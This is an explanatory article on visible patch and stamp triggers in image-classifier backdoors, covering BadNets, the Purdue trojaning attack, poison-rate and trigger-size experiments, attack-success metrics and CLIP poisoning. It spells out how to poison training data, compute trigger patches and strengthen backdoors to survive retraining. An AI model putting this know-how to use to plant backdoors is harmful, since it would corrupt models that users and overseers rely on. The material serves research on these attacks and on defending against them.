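# Visible patch and stamp triggers in image classifier backdoors

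## What a stamped trigger is and how its effect is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with an image classifier's training so that the model works normally on ordinary images but outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand when a particular mark, called the trigger, appears in the picture. The simplest trigger is a small visible pattern, such as a white square, a sticker or a logo, that replaces the pixels in one region of the image and usually has the same appearance and position every time. This is called a patch trigger, or stamp. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, date the first backdoors in neural networks to 2017. One of the best-known examples from that year is the traffic-sign classifier that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built in *BadNets*, which classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as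 a speed-limit sign.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list of classes. The picture is a grid of numbers. A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a probability for every class, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

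Training sets the network's weights using a large collection of correctly labelled images and a loss function that scores each prediction. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It is close to 0 for a confident right answer, 2.3 if the correct label got a probability of 10%, and 4.6 if it got 1%. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to lower the total loss. This can make the network rely on any feature of an image that helps predict the labels, whether or not that feature ought to matter.

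Two network designs dominate backdoor research, one of which is the convolutional network. Its early layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a bright corner does so wherever the corner appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes.

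The vision transformer is the newer design. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and added a second vector for its position. Layers of self-attention then pass information between all the patches, and an extra vector called the class token gathers the information used to predict the label. Unlike a convolutional network, which is built to process neighbouring pixels together, a transformer has to learn almost all spatial relations from data. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. These patches are unrelated to patch triggers, and a stamp 24 pixels wide in the corner of such an image would cover one of them and parts of three others. Backdoors can be planted in both designs. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*,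 ran experiments on 33 transformers whose triggers, some of them small patches, worked at least 90% of the time.

Few people train a large network from scratch. Transfer learning starts with a network that someone has already trained on a big general dataset, then either retrains only the last layers or slightly adjusts all the weights for the new task. A few thousand images can be enough because the early filters detect edges and textures that are useful for nearly any kind of picture. The user therefore inherits weights that someone else trained.

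### The stamp

Two arrays define a stamp. The mask m has one entry per pixel and fixes which pixels to overwrite. The pattern Δ has the shape of the image and holds the replacement colours. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a method for finding backdoors, wrote the operation in this general form:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

Here x is the original image, x′ is the stamped one, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask has the same value for all three colour channels of a pixel.

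Wang and colleagues stamped a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of 32-by-32 photographs of traffic signs. The mask for this stamp is 1 at the sixteen positions where the last four rows meet the last four columns, and 0 everywhere else. The pattern is 255 in every channel at those sixteen positions; its values elsewhere don't matter because the mask multiplies them by zero. A pixel inside the square with the colour (90, 120, 60) becomes 0 × (90, 120, 60) + 1 × (255, 255, 255), which is pure white. A pixel outside the square keeps its colour. The stamp changes 16 of 1,024 pixels, or 1.6% of the area.

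This mask is binary, so each pixel is either fully replaced or untouched. A blended mask has values in between. With m = 0.2, the same pixel becomes 0.8 × (90, 120, 60) + 0.2 × (255, 255, 255) = (123, 147, 99), a paler green, and the original picture still shows through. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) includes both kinds, with one attack that blends a faint Hello Kitty cartoon into whole photographs and another that pastes opaque glasses onto faces. An opaque stamp gives the network the same numbers in that region whatever the photograph shows, while a blend gives numbers that vary with the picture beneath, because it only moves them a fixed fraction of the way towards the pattern.

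*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) sorts triggers by how much of the image they cover, whether they stay the same from image to image, and whether they replace pixels or add to them. The ordinary white square is local and static, and it replaces pixels. Some triggers have only some of these properties. For example, one attack pastes in a small patch that differs for every image, so a patch made for one photograph does not work on another.

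Papers report a stamp's size in two ways that are easy to confuse. The side share is the stamp's width divided by the image's width. The area share is the number of pixels in the stamp divided by the number in the image, which for a binary mask is the mean of the mask's entries. For a square stamp on a square image, the area share is the side share squared.

In *SoK*, a systematic comparison of trigger settings, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used square stamps whose sides were 4%, 6% and 8% of the image's side. On their images of 128 by 128 pixels, an 8% stamp is about 10 pixels wide and covers about 100 of 16,384 pixels, or 0.6% of the area. Wang and colleagues reported area instead, and one of the models they examined had a square trigger that covered 7% of the image. That is more than eleven times the share covered by the 8% stamp, even though the reported percentage is lower.

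| Stamp | Image | Side share | Area share | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 32 × 32 | 12.5% | 1.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| 10 × 10 | 128 × 128 | 7.8% | 0.6% | Abad and colleagues |
| 24 × 24 | 224 × 224 | 10.7% | 1.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| 59 × 59 | 224 × 224 | 26.3% | 6.9% | Wang and colleagues |

The 128-pixel images are enlarged from 32-pixel originals, on which 8% of the side would be about two and a half pixels.

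### From stamp to backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants stamped traffic signs to come out as one particular speed limit. She makes that class her target class, t, and chooses the white square as her trigger. The German traffic-sign set that Wang and colleagues used has 35,288 training images in 43 classes. She draws a tenth of them at random, stamps each one, changes its label to t and puts it back. Someone then trains a network on the whole collection in the ordinary way. Once the model is in use, she adds the square to a new picture, and the model outputs t. (Other schemes give different classes different targets, or make the trigger work only on chosen classes.)

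The training step minimises a loss with two parts:

Σ over clean images of L(F(x), y) + Σ over stamped images of L(F(x′), t)

F is the network, L the loss on a single image, and y the correct label. As Guo and colleagues point out, this is the same loss function that an honest trainer would use, and they write it as two sums only for clarity. Dividing by the total number of images shows what the poison rate p, the share of training images that carry the trigger, does:

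average loss = (1 − p) × average over clean images + p × average over stamped images

At p = 10%, the stamped images account for a tenth of the objective. A network that ignored the square could not do well on both the clean and the stamped images, because the square distinguishes the stop signs labelled t from very similar ones labelled "stop".

Researchers define the poison rate differently. Guo and colleagues divide the number of stamped images by the number of all training images, while Dunnett and colleagues divide it by the number of clean ones. For 5,000 stamped images in a set of 50,000, the first definition gives 10% and the second 11.1%. The difference is small at low rates, but when half the set is stamped, the rates are 50% and 100%.

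The attack described so far is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the images she alters. Anyone who looks at those images can see that the labels are wrong. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily such images can be found. They hid 100 stamped images among 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the 50,000 by loss. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the stamped ones, which is more than enough to reveal the attack.

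Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, so the attacker can stamp only images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues found that stamping alone was ineffective. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed a 50% success rate for only one class. The network can already recognise a bird labelled "bird" by its features, so it learns little from the stamp. They then distorted the stamped images slightly to make the normal features harder to use, which left the trigger as the easier cue.

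Clean-label attacks still tend to need many stamped images. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports two that reached success rates of only 48% and 2% with a tenth of the target class poisoned, and therefore uses half instead. In a dataset of ten equal classes, half of one class is 5% of all the images, so a clean-label rate of 50%, measured within the target class, poisons fewer images than a dirty-label rate of 10%, measured over the whole dataset.

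### Who could do this

Gu and colleagues described two attackers. The first is a hired trainer, who receives training data and a description of the network from a customer and returns a set of weights. The trainer cannot change the customer's architecture but controls everything else, including the images, labels, learning rate and loss function, and could even set the weights by hand. The customer checks the model by measuring its accuracy on held-out images that the trainer never had, and rejects it if the accuracy falls below a threshold. A backdoored model can pass this test because none of the held-out images carries the stamp.

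Their second attacker publishes a model for others to download and adapt. He has the same freedom while training it but no control over what the user does next, so his backdoor has to survive the user's retraining, perhaps with a different list of classes. This opportunity is common. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used weights from third parties.

A third attacker can alter only part of a dataset. She might work on a data-collection team, or put images online where others will gather them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks* assumes the weakest such attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few images. In one experiment, adding 57 images with a pair of sunglasses to a face dataset of about 600,000 pictures was enough for a success rate above 90%. This attacker may not control the labels, because someone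 else may assign them, so the clean-label restriction matters most for her. Her victim also has more to inspect. Guo and colleagues note that a victim who trains the model can examine the training set, whereas someone who receives a finished model can examine only the model and the images that come in later.

All three also need someone who can put the mark into a picture that reaches the model, because the backdoor has no effect without the mark. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

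### Attack success and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images that the model labels correctly:

clean accuracy = (number of test images with F(x) = y) / (number of test images)

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of stamped test images that the model assigns to the target class, counting only images that do not belong there already:

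ASR = (number with y ≠ t and F(x′) = t) / (number with y ≠ t)

ASR and clean accuracy are informative only when reported together. A model that outputs t for every picture has an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy is only the share of test images that belong to t. Clean accuracy also needs to be compared with that of a model trained in the same way without the backdoor. Wang and colleagues report all three figures. On traffic signs, their backdoored model had an ASR of 97.4% and a clean accuracy of 96.5%, against 96.8% for the model without the backdoor. Their largest loss of accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, on a face-recognition task, but that test set had only 650 images, so the loss amounts to about 17 images.

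The condition y ≠ t is there because an image of the target class says nothing about the trigger. If the target is "bird", a stamped bird that comes out as "bird" looks like a success even when the model has ignored the stamp. With K equally common classes, leaving such images in gives

measured rate = (1/K) × a + (1 − 1/K) × ASR

where a is the share of stamped target-class images that the model still assigns to t. For an accurate model a is close to 1. A completely failed attack then scores about 10% on a ten-class dataset and 0.5% on one with 200 classes. For attacks that work the error hardly matters: a true ASR of 80% on ten classes would read as 82%.

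Not every paper explicitly excludes images that already belong to the target class. Abad and colleagues' formula divides by all stamped inputs. Their failed attacks mostly score near 10% on the two ten-class datasets and near 0% on the 200-class one, as one would expect if target-class images were counted. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also defines ASR as activations divided by triggered inputs, with no exclusion. A reported ASR of 10% on a ten-class dataset may therefore mean that the model has no backdoor.

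Neither number measures whether the model responds to the attacker's mark in particular or to any odd object in the picture. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* tested this separately with images carrying the wrong trigger. In its blending experiments, none of those images were classified as the target.

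## The first stamped backdoors: corner pixels, stickers and logos

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested the BadNets attack on handwritten digits, then on photographs of US traffic signs, then on a network that a user had retrained from US to Swedish signs. The same year, a group based mainly at Purdue University designed a stamp whose colours the attacker computes from the target network. Neither study used exactly the white corner square that many later papers call "BadNets".

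### Bright pixels on handwritten digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. Gu and colleagues used a small, ordinary network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. When trained on clean data, the network classified 99.5% of the digits correctly.

Gu and colleagues tried two triggers on images of digits, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. The single pixel is the smallest possible stamp, covering 1 of the image's 784 pixels, or 0.13% of its area. They checked that this corner is always dark in clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. The dark background also gives the pixel the same strong contrast in every image, whereas the contrast would vary in photographs.

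In the single-target attack, the trigger makes the model classify one chosen digit as another. They tested all 90 combinations of ten source classes with nine possible targets each. For each attack, they stamped the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the attacker's label and added them to the training set alongside the originals. In the attack from 1 to 5, the training set could therefore contain the same handwritten 1 twice, labelled "1" without the bright pixel and "5" with it.

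It was not obvious that this would work. An attacker who could design the network might build the backdoor from separate parts: one network to classify the digit normally, another to give the attacker's labels, and a third to detect the trigger and choose between the two answers. A hired trainer has to deliver the customer's architecture, so one standard network would have to learn all three tasks.

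With the single-pixel trigger it could, for every pair. The highest error rate on stamped images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.09%, for 1s that should have come out as 5s. The usual test set has about a thousand images of each digit, so this is roughly one image. On clean digits, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and for some pairs 0.05 points below it. (A version that turned each digit into the next one also worked on more than 99% of stamped images.)

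In some of these attacks the training error did not converge at first, and Gu and colleagues had to change training parameters such as the step size and the number of images per update. Unlike a hired trainer, an attacker who can only slip images into a dataset cannot change these parameters, so she cannot count on the same near-perfect results.

### Stickers on US traffic signs

Traffic signs are a harder case because a sign can appear anywhere in a photograph, at many sizes and angles. For this task, Gu and colleagues used an object detector, Faster R-CNN. One part extracts features from the photograph, another proposes boxes that might contain a sign, and the last classifies each box as a type of sign or as no sign. The attack targets the label from this last part. Unlike a plain image classifier, a detector can also miss the sign entirely.

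The training set had 8,612 images, with a box marked around each sign and the signs divided into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues used the boxes to put the sticker in the same place on each sign and scale it to the sign, so its position and size in pixels varied between photographs. They had no data on the sign's angle, so they could not tilt the sticker to match.

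For each sticker they trained one network to label stamped stop signs as speed limits:

| Share of signs, in % | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs classified correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits classified correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs classified correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average over clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
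| Stamped stop signs classified as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The success rates are lower than those for digits, but the sticker triggered the backdoor at least as often as the honest network classified a clean sign correctly, which was about 90% of the time.

Gu and colleagues describe the average clean accuracy as comparable to that of the honestly trained network, which is true for the yellow square and the flower. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12.0 with the bomb and 3.6 with the flower, while accuracy on stop and warning signs changed little or improved. A customer who set a minimum accuracy for each class, not just for the average, might have rejected the network with the bomb.

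They also trained networks to give stamped signs a randomly chosen wrong label, an attack meant only to make the system fail. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly but only 1.3% of stamped ones. Part of this drop occurs because the sticker hides some of the sign. The square also lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%.

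All these stickers were digital. To test a real one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a physical sticker can work, but not how often it would work at other distances or in other light.

Researchers still attack detectors with coloured squares. *BadDet+* (2026) uses a blue square on two newer detectors, FCOS and DINO, and reports similar success rates with other colours.

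### From US to Swedish signs

The transfer experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a user adapts the network to a new task. The user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to recognise five classes of Swedish signs. She enlarges the output layer from three classes to five and retrains all the fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images, leaving the convolutional layers unchanged.

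After this change, the attacker's target class may no longer exist. Gu and colleagues therefore counted the attack as successful if the Swedish network was accurate on clean signs and inaccurate on stamped ones. For comparison, they retrained a US network without the backdoor in the same way.

The honest network classified 72.7% of clean and 70.2% of stamped Swedish signs correctly, a drop of 2.5 points. The backdoored network dropped 13.3 points, from 74.9% to 61.6%. The backdoor had partly survived, but its effect was much weaker than on the US signs, since the network still classified most stamped signs correctly. A sticker can also do more harm by itself than these averages suggest. On warning signs, it lowered the honest network's accuracy from 68.1% to 50.8%.

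Gu and colleagues then made the backdoor stronger. They had noticed three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that responded to the sticker. Before handing the network to the user, they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k, so that the neurons would respond more strongly when the sticker was present. The user's retraining does not touch this layer, so the change survives it. They tried values of k up to 100:

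| k | Clean accuracy (%) | Stamped accuracy (%) | Gap between the two (points) | Points below the honest network on stamped signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | 35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 39.4 |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present. This is the result at k = 20, where accuracy on stamped images is 45.1%, compared with 70.2% for the honest network, a difference of 25.1 points. At k = 1, before any strengthening, the difference is 8.6 points. The abstract does not mention the strengthening, so a reader could easily attribute the 25-point drop to poisoned training data alone.

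At k = 20, clean accuracy is 68.3%, which is 4.4 points below the honest network and 6.6 below the backdoored network at k = 1. Gu and colleagues give the drop as 3 points, somewhat less than their own results show. The chosen neurons probably respond a little to clean signs too, since otherwise scaling them would not affect clean accuracy. Beyond k = 50, the gap between clean and stamped accuracy stays at about 28 points, and a larger k only lowers accuracy on all signs.

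### A stamp computed from the network

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues at Purdue (2018) consider a different attacker, who downloads a finished model, alters it and publishes the altered copy. This attacker has all the weights but none of the training data, which owners often keep private. They had already issued the work as a technical report in 2017, so it is a contemporary of BadNets rather than a reply to it.

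Liu and colleagues' main example is VGG-Face, a public network that recognises 2,622 people. The attacker wants the network to identify any face with the stamp on it as one of them, the actor A.J. Buckley. She first chooses the stamp's shape and position, called its mask, but she does not choose its colours. The researchers tried a square, the outline of the Apple logo and a watermark that spreads across the picture.

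Instead, she selects a neuron in one of the middle layers and looks for the colours that excite it most. Starting from random values inside the mask and zeros everywhere else, she lowers the cost

cost = (v − f(x))²

where f(x) is the neuron's activation for the input x, and v is a high value that she would like it to reach. Each step changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

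x ← x − r · (m ⊙ ∂cost/∂x)

Here r is the step size. Multiplying by the mask m keeps all pixels outside the stamp at zero. The result is a patch of colours in the shape of the square or logo that looks meaningless to a person but strongly activates the chosen neuron.

Liu and colleagues pick the neuron whose connections to the preceding layer have the largest total weight, ignoring signs. In one test, the stamp colours they found raised such a neuron's value from 0 to 107, while a randomly selected neuron stayed at 0. After retraining, the stamp worked on 91.6% of the original faces with the well-connected neuron and on 47.4% with the random one.

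The attacker still needs images to retrain with. She makes them by a similar search for each person the network can identify, starting from an average of many public face photographs and adjusting it until the network confidently classifies it as that person. The images mostly look nothing like the people concerned, but they can stand in for the missing photographs. She adds each image to the retraining set twice, once unstamped with its own label and once stamped with the label "A.J. Buckley". She then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron. This strengthens the path from that neuron to the target class and weakens other connections to the target, so that the network does not start classifying unstamped faces as the target.

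Liu and colleagues ran all this on a laptop. For the face network, finding the stamp took 13 minutes and retraining took under four hours. Making the substitute images took 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days), although they write elsewhere that the attack can corrupt a very complex model within a day.

### Why not just use any logo?

Liu and colleagues also tried using an arbitrary logo, which would be simpler. They found that such a logo affects a great many neurons slightly but none strongly. Retraining has to enlarge many weights to turn these weak signals into a confident answer, which disturbs the recognition of ordinary faces. In one attempt, they assumed access to part of the training data, looked for the neurons that reacted most to a given logo and increased their influence on the output. Accuracy on clean faces was 65%, and the stamp worked on only 64% of faces.

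Another attempt left out the substitute images and continued training the network on public photographs of other people, with the stamp added. The stamp then worked on 99% of those photographs, but on only 36% of the faces from the network's original training data. This kind of training changes the weights too little to override what the network had already learned about those faces.

A plain yellow square did work well in BadNets, where Gu and colleagues trained on real images and could change every layer. Their networks could therefore develop new features for the sticker, whereas the attacker in the Purdue design keeps the early layers fixed and has to use existing features. A later experiment suggests that the lack of real images matters more than the fixed layers. In 2019, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last four layers of a VGG-Face network on 5,850 real photographs of 65 people,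 using a plain white square as the trigger, and the attack worked 97% of the time. The task was easier with 65 people instead of 2,622, so the comparison is not exact, but an arbitrary stamp can evidently work without training a network from scratch.

The shape of an optimised stamp also affected its success rate. On faces from the original training data, the Apple logo succeeded 95.5% of the time, the square 86.8% and the watermark 59.1%. On photographs of people outside that data, all three reached 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute the watermark's lower rate to pooling, a step in which the network keeps only the strongest response in each small region. A watermark spreads its pixels thinly over the image, so its responses are less likely to be the strongest in any region.

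Liu and colleagues released their altered models and triggers, and two of the face networks became test cases. Wang and colleagues named them Trojan Square, whose trigger is a stamp in the bottom right corner, and Trojan Watermark, whose trigger is a stamp made of text and a symbol. Each stamp covers about 7% of the image. Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 99.9% for Trojan Square and 97.6% for Trojan Watermark, far above the 59.1% that Liu and colleagues had reported for a watermark. Transparency may explain the difference, since the released models may use opaque stamps. In the original experiments, success rose from 86.8% to 98.8% when an opaque trigger replaced one that was 30% transparent.

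Liu and colleagues also ran a transfer test much like the Swedish one. They took a backdoored network that estimated people's ages and retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. It classified 76.2% of clean faces and 56.0% of stamped ones correctly, compared with 76.7% and 74.8% for a network without a backdoor. With only two possible answers, 56.0% is close to guessing. In both studies, the backdoor still lowered accuracy on stamped images after the network was retrained for new classes, but the attacker could no longer choose which class the network would output.

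### What later work copied

The practice of putting the trigger in a corner comes from BadNets, which used the corner of MNIST digit images because it was always dark. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attack for colour photographs, they put the stamp in the bottom right corner so that it would not cover a face or a sign.

The white square is harder to trace to the original BadNets study. Gu and colleagues used bright pixels on greyscale digits and a yellow square on signs. Wang and colleagues later used a white square on all four of their BadNets tasks, choosing its shape and colour so that the mark would be unique and would not occur naturally in the images. Some researchers have since attributed the white square to the 2017 study. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), for example, describes BadNets as an attack that replaces part of the image with a white square.

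The BadNets single-target attack always had a particular source class, such as stop signs, rather than sending every class to one target, and the survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) still describes it that way. The rule that any stamped image should be classified as the same target appears in the Purdue attack and in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, also from 2017. Wang and colleagues adopted this rule for their version of BadNets, with one randomly chosen target per task. Definitions have since included it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) defines a trigger as a change to the image that makes the model output one fixed target label with high probability, without reference to source classes.

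Recent experiments often combine all three choices. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) puts a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of images from every class except class 0 and relabels them as class 0, following what it calls the general BadNets framework. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) also uses a white 3-by-3 corner patch, with a random target for each model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It uses the default trigger settings of BackdoorBox, a widely used open-source toolbox. Such defaults probably do much to keep the convention going, since researchers who use the toolbox get the white patch without having to choose it.

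The convention has also spread to vision encoders, large networks that turn images into features for many later tasks. Two of the attacks that *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tries to detect use a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the lower right corner. A third uses an optimised patch in the centre, which is closer to the Purdue design.

Even so, the name "BadNets" can refer to marks other than a white square. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses it for a coloured 2-by-2-pixel square and for a small picture of an apple. Two papers that report results against "BadNets" may therefore have used different marks, and possibly neither tested the original case of a sticker that has an effect only on a stop sign.

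## How poison rate and trigger size affect success

Stamping more training images and using a larger stamp both tend to raise the attack success rate, but they also make the attack easier for the victim to notice. How much each one helps depends on how much of the network the victim trains. A stamp that fails in a network with mostly frozen layers can work easily in one that learns all its weights from the poisoned data.

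### Eleven thousand backdoored models

In *SoK* (2023), Abad and colleagues varied poison rate and trigger size together. They adapted four pretrained convolutional networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) to three datasets: the MNIST digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the 200 classes of photographs in TinyImageNet. The stamp was a plain square whose side was 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's side, and the poison rate was 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%. They also used five stamp positions and three colours, and trained every combination five times.

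That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 10,800 models. The paper's total of 11,120 also includes 320 models with two other kinds of trigger, which change the whole image slightly. (The total counts green stamps on all three datasets, although the paper also says that green was left out on MNIST. Without those models it would be 1,200 lower.)

Each stamped image took the place of its original, so the training sets stayed the same size. On the standard training sets, the four rates correspond to these numbers of stamped images:

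| Training set | Images | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The same poison rate can produce very different shares of stamped images within the target class. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so at a 2% rate the 1,000 stamped images are a minority of those with the target label. A TinyImageNet class has only 500 training images, so at the same rate the 2,000 stamped images outnumber the clean ones by four to one.

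Abad and colleagues froze most of each network. In GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet, they trained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. As in the Purdue attack, the backdoor has to rely on existing features, which makes it harder to learn than in a network trained from scratch. Some of the attacks that failed below might have succeeded if they had trained the whole network.

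The backdoors reduced clean accuracy only slightly. At the 2% rate, average accuracy was less than one percentage point below that of the clean models in 11 of the 12 pairs of network and dataset, and for VGG on MNIST it was slightly higher. The exception was ResNet on TinyImageNet, which fell from 84.0% to 81.9%. These averages cover all trigger sizes, positions and colours, including the many attacks that failed, so they do not measure how much a working backdoor reduces clean accuracy.

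### Size against rate in frozen networks

Trigger size affected success more than poison rate did. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, a black square in the bottom right corner worked on ResNet about 40% of the time when its side was 6% of the image's width, and more than 90% of the time at 8%, which is only 1.8 times the area. On GoogLeNet, with the square in the top right corner, the success rate rose from about 10% to more than 80% as the square grew.

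How much the poison rate mattered depended on the size. With a 4% stamp, more poisoned images could raise success a great deal, while with an 8% stamp they made almost no difference. From this Abad and colleagues concluded that size contributes more than rate. The ranges they tested make the comparison fairly even, since going from 4% to 8% of the side quadruples the stamp's area, and going from 0.5% to 2% quadruples the number of stamped images. But the conclusion holds only within those ranges. No stamp of any size works if the attacker poisons nothing, so at low enough rates the number of images has to matter more. (Position and colour also changed the results, in ways that differed between datasets.)

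A short calculation suggests why size should matter so much when most layers are frozen. Let h be the list of feature values that the frozen layers produce for a clean picture, and d the change in those values when someone adds the stamp. The last layer has a set of weights w for each class and scores the class by multiplying w with the features and adding up. Leaving out constant terms, the stamped picture goes to the target class t instead of its true class y if

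w_t · (h + d) > w_y · (h + d)

which is the same as

(w_t − w_y) · d > (w_y − w_t) · h

The right-hand side is the true class's lead over the target in the clean picture, and the left-hand side is what the stamp contributes. Training on more stamped images can change the weights but not d, because the layers that produce d are frozen. If d is small, the weights have to be large in its direction, and those large weights then disturb the scores of clean pictures too. A bigger stamp makes d itself bigger. In a fully trainable network, training can enlarge d by building features that respond to the stamp, so a small stamp is less of a handicap. (The calculation is a simplification for the three networks whose batch-normalisation layers could still learn.)

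AlexNet partly fits this account. When Abad and colleagues froze everything except its last layer, the attack success rate was close to 0%. They then unfroze the network one step at a time, starting from the output. The backdoor began to work only when all three fully connected layers were trainable, so they retrained all three for the main experiments. Most of the stamps still worked poorly. On MNIST, a white square in the bottom left corner had a success rate of about 10%, the level expected from a failed attack on ten classes, when its side was 4% or 6% of the image's. At 8%, the success rate reached up to 80%.

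Abad and colleagues are unsure why AlexNet resists the attack. They suggest that larger networks have more capacity to store a backdoor, and VGG, which has the most neurons of the four, was usually the easiest to attack, especially at the 0.5% rate. But they note that capacity cannot be the whole reason, because retraining more of AlexNet's layers helped the attack without making the network larger. Another possible reason they give is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Unlike VGG, AlexNet applies dropout directly to the output of the last convolutional layer.

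Batch normalisation is another possible reason. AlexNet has no batch normalisation layers, so its convolutional part was completely fixed, while the other three networks could rescale their signals at many depths. The experiments do not separate this from the other explanations. The paper also describes AlexNet's convolutional layers as frozen in one place and unfrozen in another.

The 320 models with whole-image triggers show that a large trigger area alone is not enough for a high success rate. One of these triggers, SSBA, adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and the other, WaNet, warps the picture slightly. At a 2% poison rate, SSBA's success rate was at most 90% and WaNet's at most 59%, compared with 99% for the square. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Both change far more pixels than an 8% stamp does, but they change each one much less.

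### Does the count or the share matter?

A poison rate of 0.5% means 250 images in the CIFAR-10 training set and 15,000 in a dataset of three million. A large dataset is therefore hard to poison if an attack's success depends on the share of images poisoned, but its size offers little protection if success depends on the number.

For a fixed number of passes through the training data, the number of stamped images determines how many times the network trains on the stamp. Abad and colleagues used batches of 128 images on CIFAR-10. With 250 stamped images among 50,000, the average batch contains 0.64 of them, and one pass takes 391 batches. If the same 250 images sit among 500,000, the average batch contains only 0.064, but a pass takes ten times as many batches, so the network still sees 250 stamped images per pass. The poison rate p, which is the share of training images that are stamped,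 sets how much those images contribute to the average loss. It also determines how long the network goes between one stamped image and the next, and so how much of the stamp's effect ordinary training can undo.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested a backdoor on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. They stamped a small checkerboard on various pictures, paired these with captions that mention the target class, and trained the whole model on the poisoned data. With 300 stamped pictures among three million, a poison rate of 0.01%, the stamp made the model choose the target class about 50% of the time.

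Measuring that success rate took 32 trained models for every setting, so for further tests they used a cheaper score. It compares how similar the model finds two stamped pictures with how similar it finds two ordinary ones:

score = (average similarity of stamped pairs − average similarity of clean pairs) / spread of the clean pairs

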